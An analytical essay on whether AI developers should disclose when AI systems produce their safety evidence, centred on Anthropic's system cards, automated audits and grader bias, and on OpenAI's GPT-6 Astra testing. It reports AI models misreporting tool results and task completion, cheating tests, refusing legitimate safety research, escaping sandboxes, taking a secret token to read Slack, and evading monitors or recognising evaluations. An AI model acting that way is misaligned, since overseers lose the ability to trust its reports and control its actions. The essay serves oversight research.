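# Disclosure duties when AI developers rely on AI-generated safety conclusions

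## AI-produced safety evidence and the case for disclosing it

AI-produced safety evidence is any test result, analysis or argument about an AI model's safety that an AI system produced in whole or in part. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now use such evidence when they decide whether to release a model or deploy it internally. Laws in California, New York and the European Union specify what some of these companies must report about their safety work. A newer question is whether the reports should also state which tests an AI ran and which conclusions an AI reached.

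### How a developer decides that a model is safe

Developers mostly judge their models by rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger protection if a model had them. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Another threshold concerns AI research and is reached if AI has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve.

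Before a release, the company tests the model against these thresholds and publishes the results in a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the company judged the model to have CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, acknowledged "some uncertainty", and kept the previous version's biological safeguards. Three weeks later, the company assessed Claude Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Staff base such decisions on many results rather than a single score, and an error in one judgement can carry over into the next.

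A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely takes this form. Its argument about misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument also covers internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models within the company, which can be extensive. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributed much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to models the company had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased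 model can do a great deal of work before it has one.

### The work that AI systems now do

AI systems are used at many steps of this process. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an early stage of automation in which AI agents generate test situations and check a model's outputs for misbehaviour, and it points to existing work of both kinds. In an automated behavioural audit, one model probes another in many simulated situations and a grader model scores the transcripts. Automated monitors also review what a model did during its training and evaluations.

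When a developer monitors its internal use of AI, people may see very little of the material. Mint, in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reported Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human each week, and software alone reviews the rest.

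AI systems also comment on the finished argument. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A review like that is an AI-generated safety conclusion, which is a judgement about safety, such as "This model shows no dangerous goals", rather than the evidence behind it, such as a score of 2 out of 10 on a transcript.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how far this has gone across a whole company. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. As Mint explained, "leads" is the fifth of six levels on a scale by the research group Epoch AI, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and it covers research and development in general, so the share for safety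 testing could be higher or lower. The company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR's outside investigation lends the general picture some support. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this measures speed and does not verify the 26% figure.

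### How an assessment can mislead without sabotage

Disclosing that an AI produced a safety result matters partly because the result can depend on which AI was used. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models reason about laboratory procedures, researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-mark 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra had marked under the same instructions. The two graders gave exactly the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level, but the average score rose from 0.414 to 0.471. Every model's score rose, and Claude Opus 5, now marking its own answers, gained the most, from 0.550 to 0.656. It may have favoured its own work, but stronger models tended to gain more anyway, and one change of grader on 20 tasks cannot separate the two explanations. A developer using a cut-off of 0.6 would have reached opposite findings about Claude Opus 5 depending on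 the grader.

Bowkis and colleagues give a more general reason. They argue that even if the AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing an aim of its own), a developer could end up with a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. They criticize a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research to show that the next generation is safe. This research leads to what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement.

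Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that experts agree on the answer, such as whether a proof is right or a program runs. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding what a paper implies, and human judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed as well as variable. Safety research involves many such tasks. A developer cannot put a model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so researchers measure proxies, such as performance on honesty tests, and then judge how informative those proxies are. Humans also make errors in this kind of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a light-carrying aether without good evidence. Experiments eventually corrected them, but an over-optimistic safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

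Bowkis and colleagues offer five reasons why errors in AI-made research should be harder to find than errors in human research. The most basic is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to reviewers. Training therefore tends to remove the mistakes reviewers can spot, and those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.

AI systems also make alien mistakes, which a human colleague would be unlikely to make and a reviewer is therefore not looking for. The paper's example is an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can read what the test is for. Such a mistake feeds evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which can make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. This ability is growing. In Anthropic's automated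 audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 36% for Opus 5.5. A score that high means the model's internal states linked a suspicion of testing to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave little indication of how far the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scores are also AI-produced evidence, since a judge model assigned them. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and it also draws on other sources, including outside testers and monitoring during training.

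The design of a test can also affect how safe a model appears. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared plain and more realistic versions of automated audits that began from the same scenarios. In the realistic version, the number of transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with a harmful request disguised as legitimate rose from 4 to 19. The number in which Claude Opus 4.8 made false reports during long tasks, such as claiming to have sent an email when it had no email tool, rose from 5 to 14. Someone who saw only the plain audits would have had a more favorable view of both models.

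The paper's third concern is that AI-generated research is correlated. Copies of one model share their weights (the numbers that training produces) and their training data, so they are apt to share blind spots. Another concern is that agents produce more research, faster, which leaves more errors in total, more hidden connections between results, and reviewers under pressure to hurry. The remaining concern is longer-term and has the least bearing on the system cards of 2026. A method for making a far more intelligent system safe might rest on concepts that humans cannot follow, in which case no reviewer could find an error in it.

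These five reasons contribute to two kinds of failure. In an output-level failure, a single piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. In an aggregation-level failure, each piece is sound within its stated uncertainty, but combining them produces an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one agent, each giving some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that each paper had a 30% chance of looking this reassuring even if the successor were scheming. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten would look reassuring despite scheming would be 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how such models work, that the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that all ten would look reassuring if it were. The chance is then at least one in ten. A reader who checked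 the papers one by one would not see this difference without knowing that they had a common source.

This case rests on argument rather than measurement, since the paper does not compare error counts in AI-made and human-made research. It does cite developers' own figures for bad behaviour on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But it grants that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, and that at the early stage humans still make most of the judgements that matter. Its most immediately forceful point is a smaller one about routine automated testing, which still involves choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the situation, how to read a transcript and how to present the result. When an AI makes those choices, a reader of the final percentage cannot tell unless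 the developer discloses it.

### What automated testing does better

People could not do much of this testing by hand, and a small number of tests can easily miss rare misbehaviour. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios to test whether its models break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. A tester who ran only 30 scenarios would have had about a 39% chance of seeing no such case.

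Automation may also be better at finding weaknesses. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders it pays bounties for getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with the bounty programmes it had run from April to September, and declared the goal met in October on its own assessment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and still worked on a benchmark held back from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already measure these faults, which puts the work towards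 the crisp end of the range. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is hopeful about such empirical work because it resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating.

Grader models often agree with people, too. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark on gaps in research proposals, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with human judges 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the question. The 93% figure somewhat overstates its performance, because nearly all the items for that question had the same right answer and a grader could often agree by chance. Agreement beyond chance was lower there than on a question with 91% raw agreement. Serious misbehaviour is rare in most safety tests, so high agreement rates on them deserve the same caution.

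Human evidence can also be weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. METR's review of the report (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size and question framing, among other problems. So an AI having produced a result is no reason to discount it. But knowing that an AI produced it helps readers judge which errors to look for, and whether ten agreeing results are closer to ten independent pieces of evidence or to one.

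### Three audiences, two things to disclose

A developer could disclose this information to the public, a regulator or an outside reviewer, and each can use different information. The public gets the least detail and cannot check it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that information about the automation of AI research currently comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A regulator can use legal powers to demand material and can keep it confidential. An outside reviewer sees what the developer agrees to show. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and kept the right to redact non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic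 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote of a companion METR report, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A developer can disclose the evidence behind a safety decision or the decision itself. Disclosure about the evidence covers details such as which model graded a test and how many of its scores a person checked. Disclosure about the decision covers what the developer concluded and whether it relied on AI-produced evidence, meaning that by its own standard it could not have justified the decision without that evidence. Disclosing the evidence does not always reveal the decision. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold for AI research. The next day it told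 investors in a filing that the company had met that threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a reader with every test result for Mythos 5.2 could not have worked out the second statement from the first. Even full access to the evidence does not settle the decision. METR read the private version of the August report and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but still thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

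## Anthropic: system cards in which Claude tests Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had helped with its own evaluation. Staff working under time pressure had used it extensively to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. They did this through Claude Code, which lets the model read, edit and run programs. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure its capabilities. It added that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand as models improve and schedules stay tight.

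The disclosure is one paragraph in a card of more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic did not identify the tests Opus 4.6 had worked on, the code it had changed or the results it had analysed. The company also did not say whether a person had reviewed the changes, or whether anyone had repeated a test with code the model had not touched. It wrote that it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations, but did not describe them.

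By 6 March Anthropic had revised the card four times. One revision lowered a benchmark score from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved check found three more instances of cheating. The changelog lists no addition to the paragraph on debugging. A similarly detailed account of the code changes would have answered most of the open questions.

### Why Anthropic judged the risk to be small

Anthropic thought the debugging had not created a significant risk because it believed that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

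The second reason depends partly on Claude's own work. For example, to look for warning signs during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised them and then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, so anything missing from a summary could not affect the rating. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with an evaluation, the tampering would have produced a reassuring result. Outsiders cannot tell how far this circularity goes without knowing which tools the model helped to debug.

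Other evidence relates more closely to the debugging itself. In one test, Anthropic asked models to write a classifier for its internal use, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the code, whereas the older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time. Anthropic also re-ran 9,000 past coding requests from its own staff with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. It acknowledged that the classifier scenario was contrived and that a model's behaviour there might depend on whether it suspected it was being tested. It also reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing.

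Outside testers could add little in the time available. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that a model might sabotage very rarely or only when confident of not being caught. Apollo Research received its first version of the model on 24 January. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but decided against a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

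Anthropic's two reasons concern deliberate sabotage and do not address ordinary mistakes. The same card describes some mistakes that would matter in a debugging assistant. When a tool returned a surprising result, Opus 4.6 sometimes reported the result it had expected instead. In one case, a tool answered a maths problem with 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Researchers examining the model's internal workings traced the switch to an answer it had computed before calling the tool, but they also found signs that it then recognised its report as misleading. During training, the model sometimes declared a programming task complete because some of the tests had passed. An assistant with these habits could distort the analysis of an evaluation without any hidden goal, which is the kind of failure that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

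Opus 4.6 also sometimes refused to help with safety research. One researcher asked for code to make test prompts harder to recognise as tests. The model's stated reason for refusing was that this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them. It refused 14% of the requests in Anthropic's own set of such cases, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. The person making a request can see a refusal but may miss a subtle error in working code.

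The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the decision to release the model under what Anthropic then called AI Safety Level 3 protections. But in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the card, he argued that the company's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

His criticism covers more than AI-produced evidence, and some parts of the decision depended on Claude more than others. Specialist teams at Anthropic reported on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and another senior officer made the final decision. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had once expected to settle whether the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of the 16 participants thought the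 model could do this with current or near-future tools. Claude had a much larger part in the alignment assessment.

### How the automated behavioural audit works

To prepare for automated behavioural audits, researchers with a range of backgrounds spent many person-days thinking up situations in which a model might behave dangerously or surprisingly. For Opus 4.6, they had about 770 written instructions, each describing a situation or topic to investigate. Anthropic gave these instructions to an investigator model, a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.5, which is more willing to simulate wrongdoing because it lacks the training that makes a released model refuse harmful requests.

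The investigator then simulates an environment for the target model, the model under test. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user, and invents tools and their output. It can also insert words into the target's side of the conversation to see whether the target continues in the same way. If one approach doesn't work, it can rewind the conversation and try another. A classifier screens its moves for needlessly unrealistic details. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gave the investigator a small library of real internal transcripts, code and documents to make simulated tasks inside the company more realistic.

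A grader model reads each finished transcript and scores it for more than twenty characteristics, such as deception of the user, cooperation with misuse and intent to sabotage. Anthropic averages the scores. It repeated the instructions three times and reported a total of about 2,400 investigations per model and around 100,000 queries to the model. It used the same investigator, grader and instructions for every model in the comparison.

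Even here, the grader's identity is not entirely clear. One chart's caption names a helpful-only Claude Opus 4 as both investigator and grader, while another's names Opus 4.5. The surrounding text supports Opus 4.5, so the first caption is probably left over from an earlier card. Anthropic did give the judge's exact dated version for a much smaller test of whether models would help users produce fraudulent science. That precision would have been more useful for the main audit, because changing the grader can shift the scores, as *BenchBench-Protocol* found with laboratory tasks.

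People enter the process at the end, when Anthropic's staff read transcripts that had scored highly for misuse. They found, for instance, that Opus 4.6 would often write hate-speech posts if told that the posts were training data for a hate-speech detector. In rare cases it gave significant help with explosives or illicit drugs when the request used scientific language. The description of the audit omits how many transcripts people read and how often they agreed with the grader. Selecting transcripts by their scores is better for catching false alarms than misses, because people are unlikely to read a harmful transcript with a low score.

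Averages can also hide differences in severity. Anthropic gives the example of one model that provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons 25% of the time and another that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both could get similar middling scores for cooperation with misuse. The company therefore included appendix charts that separate the frequency of bad behaviour from its severity.

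The audit's size gives some protection against rare failures, but only if the grader can detect them. If 2,400 independent investigations turned up no instance of a dangerous behaviour, and the grader detects every case, one could be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one in 800 such investigations. If the grader detects half the cases, the limit rises to about one in 400. If it cannot detect the behaviour at all, the result sets no limit, and more investigations would not help. The real investigations are also not fully independent, since they share instructions.

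Anthropic has some direct evidence that the method works. In a separate exercise, it trained models to sabotage the company, and the automated audit identified them with a human reviewer's help. The scores alone did not distinguish some of the dangerous models from models that merely behaved erratically. This is a good reason to keep people in the process and to disclose how much they do. The title of the write-up limits the claim to "an overt saboteur", so the exercise offers less reassurance about a model that hides its intentions well.

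In one part of the assessment, AI systems also chose what to investigate. Anthropic ran two open-ended audits of Opus 4.6, one on misalignment and one on the model's welfare. In each, twenty investigators worked in parallel, a model read their combined findings and proposed twenty new lines of inquiry, and another twenty investigators pursued them. The cycle ran about fifty times. The misalignment audit found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for help making controlled drugs but sometimes complied when the same request used molecular formulas or was written as an advanced exam question. Human testers might never have tried so many variations. But a model that repeatedly chooses what to investigate next may keep missing the same kind of problem.

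### Favouritism and shared blind spots

Claude might be lenient when grading Claude. Anthropic tested this by asking models to read records of an AI agent's work and score its behaviour for safety from 0 to 10. Some records contained unacceptable actions, such as the agent giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. A model outside the test had produced all the records, but the prompt attributed each one either to Claude or to another company's frontier model. Any difference between the two sets of scores therefore came from the attribution.

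Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both gave measurably more lenient scores to work labelled as Claude's, especially when reminded that they were Claude themselves. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. These results are fairly reassuring about the main audit, where Opus 4.5 did the grading, but less so about the review of training transcripts, which Anthropic had assigned to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not report whether it had told Sonnet 4.5 whose transcripts they were.

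A small, constant leniency would also do little harm to a comparison between two Claude models, because it would raise both results. Anthropic's main conclusion from the audit, that Opus 4.6 behaved about as well as Opus 4.5, was such a comparison. Leniency would matter more for a claim that a model's misbehaviour falls below some fixed level, or for a comparison with other companies' models.

Anthropic acknowledged that its test did not measure whether a grader recognises Claude's work without a label. The test also could not detect shared blind spots. A grader that ignores labels could still miss a model's error because it reasons in the same way as that model. It would then misjudge the transcript equally under either label, and the test would show no favouritism.

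A comparison using Petri, a public toolkit that Anthropic adapted from its internal audit, comes closer to answering this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted as investigators, and Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each scored every transcript. Across 362 investigations per model, Opus 4.6 was consistently at or near the top on the safety measures. That makes it unlikely that its good results came purely from Claude grading Claude. But Anthropic charted the average of the three graders' scores, which does not show whether the Claude grader was more generous than the other two or which transcripts they disagreed about. Those disagreements would be among the most useful results to publish, because they show where one family of models detects something that another misses. Graders from different companies might still miss some of the same problems, because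 developers train on much of the same public text.

Other kinds of evidence can reveal what readers of transcripts would miss. For example, Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising evaluations but mentioned them less often. In Anthropic's audit, it voiced suspicion of being tested less often than Opus 4.5, an apparent improvement. The AI Security Institute found the same pattern, with Opus 4.6 mentioning evaluation in 2.3% of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 11.0%. But when the Institute asked the models to pick which of two conversations was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 was right 72% of the time. A grader that relied on what the model wrote would have missed the improvement in recognising evaluations, whichever developer built the grader.

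Anthropic itself drew attention to this problem. It also altered Opus 4.6's internal representations of evaluation awareness and concluded that this awareness might modestly reduce concerning behaviour in tests. It believed the model would have behaved only slightly worse even if it had been much less suspicious of being tested. Such work reduces the dependence on graders but does not eliminate it. In some of the interpretability work, for example, a Claude-based system chose which flagged transcripts were worth attention.

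### Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment

According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic added a step after testing Claude Opus 4.7: it had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it had unveiled in April, review a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section. Mythos Preview pointed out that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, that questions about evaluation awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed and published the criticism.

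One of those open questions was serious. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representations of being evaluated, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. All Things How reported that Anthropic thought the finding was worth further work and had not fully resolved it before release. Readers who skipped the technical material could still find the problem in the review.

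The review is useful mainly as a check on candour. A model that reads a draft can flag an unsupported conclusion or a buried caveat, but it cannot tell from the draft alone whether a grader scored the transcripts correctly or whether anyone left out an unfavourable result. To judge how much weight to give the review, readers would need to know whether Mythos Preview also had access to the transcripts and internal discussions, what instructions it received and whether anyone edited the final text. They would also need to know how many reviews Anthropic generated, because a company could publish the mildest of several and still truthfully describe it as Claude's own.

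METR (2026) provides a good example of such a statement. Its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a note on independence, in which METR states that it worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the text, that Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version. A similar note could accompany a review by Claude, but Claude's approval of the final wording would mean less because Anthropic trained Claude and decides what it sees.

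The reviewer, Mythos Preview, was a different and more capable model than Opus 4.7, the model under review, which reduces the risk of a model approving its own work. But Anthropic developed both models, so the concern about shared blind spots applies to the review as well as the audit.

### How the cards changed after February

The audit became broader during 2026. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports 2,300 investigations based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. That is about 50% more scenarios than for Opus 4.6, with fewer repetitions of each. This makes the audit more likely to find an unfamiliar problem, but makes it harder to tell whether a given problem was a fluke.

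The results generally improved as well. In June, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. It found that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than recent models in the larger Opus and Mythos classes. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on the audit, surpassing Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. In September, it announced that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

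Readers cannot check this progress by comparing scores across cards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic explained that it updates the grading criteria for each generation of models to keep up with new risks and more capable graders. It rescores the older models under the new criteria, which makes the comparison within one card fair, but every claim of improvement then depends on the newest grader's scores for both the old and new models. Improving scores could mean that the models are safer or that training mainly removed the faults the audit can detect, and readers could not tell which from the audit scores alone.

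Better scores do not necessarily mean less risk. *Section 4a* of the notes on the Mythos Preview card reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned yet "by a significant margin", but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but conceded that the testing "still has limits". The scenarios based on real incidents are a valuable addition because they present problems that no researcher or model invented. Anthropic also allowed more time for testing before it released Mythos 5.2 in November. Dianne Penn, who leads its research product management, told the press that the latest models had gone through longer testing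 periods with more, and newer, kinds of evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had said it let Opus 4.6 debug its own evaluations because of time pressure, so longer testing may have reduced the need for such shortcuts, though this does not establish that Claude did less of the work.

Outside testing also expanded. Help Net Security reported that the AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic's sandbox tests also leave comparatively little to a grader's judgement, because it is much easier to establish from a log whether a model opened a particular file than to establish from a transcript whether it meant to deceive. In the sandbox tests, the rate at which models used outside credentials or files fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1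 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Evaluation awareness still complicates these results, since Mythos 5.2 might have behaved better because it suspected a test.

Anthropic therefore disclosed more about the coverage of its tests as the year went on, and with Claude's review it began to publish criticism of its own assessment. It is harder to tell whether its disclosures about Claude's role improved as well. In the launch announcement for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the audit as a suite that "tests Claude across thousands of simulated scenarios". This description indicates the audit's breadth but does not identify the model that awarded the scores. The trend would be easier to see if every card reported, in the same form, the exact version of each grader, the number of transcripts that people read, and how often those people disagreed with the grader.

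### Claude's ratings of its own contribution

The same circularity affects Anthropic's measure of how far it has automated its research. The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but Anthropic used Claude models to make the ratings.

The self-preference test offers only limited reassurance here, because it measured leniency towards unsafe behaviour, while the index depends on judging who deserves credit for a piece of work. The index would overstate the pace of automation if the model overrated its own contribution, and understate it if the model gave the supervising human too much credit. Anthropic could estimate the error by asking the staff involved to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Publishing the disagreements would be more informative to outsiders than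 reporting the index to another decimal place.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also makes the pace of automation relevant to release decisions. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI, and said that findings from external testing were consistent with this. But METR had only ten business days of access to the model for its capability tests, which covered five tasks, and it says in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. METR also did not try to assess the model's alignment. The outside test therefore supports Anthropic's general picture of the model's research abilities, but it does not confirm the threshold decision or check the results of the behavioural audit.

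The disagreement sharpened with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's judgement that the model had not met the threshold for AI research. He cited METR's estimate of the acceleration, about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a newer internal model, but he considered the two reasonably close in ability. He argued that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold when the estimate was so uncertain and so near to 2.

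Mowshowitz accepted the company's decision on biological weapons, where people supplied much of the evidence. Teams of experts had worked on hard research problems with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, yet no report from these exercises had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he wanted to know what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

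## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: what their safety documents say about automated testing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rates the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement.

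AI systems did a lot of the testing. Attacker models wrote prompts to get past Astra's refusals, a language model simulated the tools in some tests, and other models read Astra's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about five groups of tests. Where OpenAI does not describe a grader, the grader could have been a person, a simple program or an AI.

| Test | What AI did | Named grader | Agreement with human graders | Human checks | Part in the decision |
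|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks | Simulated tools, judged realism, flagged misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for realism; no name for the monitor that flagged misbehaviour | No figure | No account of how many flags people read | Extra signal about the risk of internal use |
| Reasoning about being graded or monitored | Read Astra's reasoning | GPT-5.4 Thinking | No figure | No account | Guide to how far to trust other alignment tests |
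| Ease of monitoring | Judged what Astra had done from full or partial records | GPT-5.6 Sol | No figure | People read some of the monitor's errors | Weakness that OpenAI set against better alignment results |
| Hacking benchmarks | Judged whether an attack used the intended flaw | No name | No figure | Experts supervised separate attacks on real software | Evidence for the Critical rating |
| Open-ended laboratory questions | No account of the grading | No name | No figure | Experts supplied scores for comparison | Evidence for the High rating |

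Even the named graders are not fully identified. OpenAI warns that its results for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" can refer to more than one system. The missing agreement figures are a bigger problem. For one hacking benchmark, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably trace an attack to the flaw behind it, so it added an AI agent that audits the attacker's work and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the attack. This is probably an improvement, because the repair check has a clear outcome, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the new agent was right.

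### Counting misbehaviour in simulated work

In the most ambitious of these tests, OpenAI estimated how Astra would behave as a coding agent inside the company. It took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding tool, and removed the final turn from each conversation. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced a new one, with a language model supplying the tools' responses.

A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73, and neither received any at level 4.

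There were only 107 serious flags in total, so people could have read them all. OpenAI describes four of Astra's, but it doesn't report whether staff confirmed the rest or looked for cases the monitor had missed, which could distort the comparison. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before and during its work. In other tests in the card, Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there, so some of the fall could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. For this to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's. That would be a large difference, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that monitors can recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. Detection rates for both models on these tasks would show how much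 of the improvement is real.

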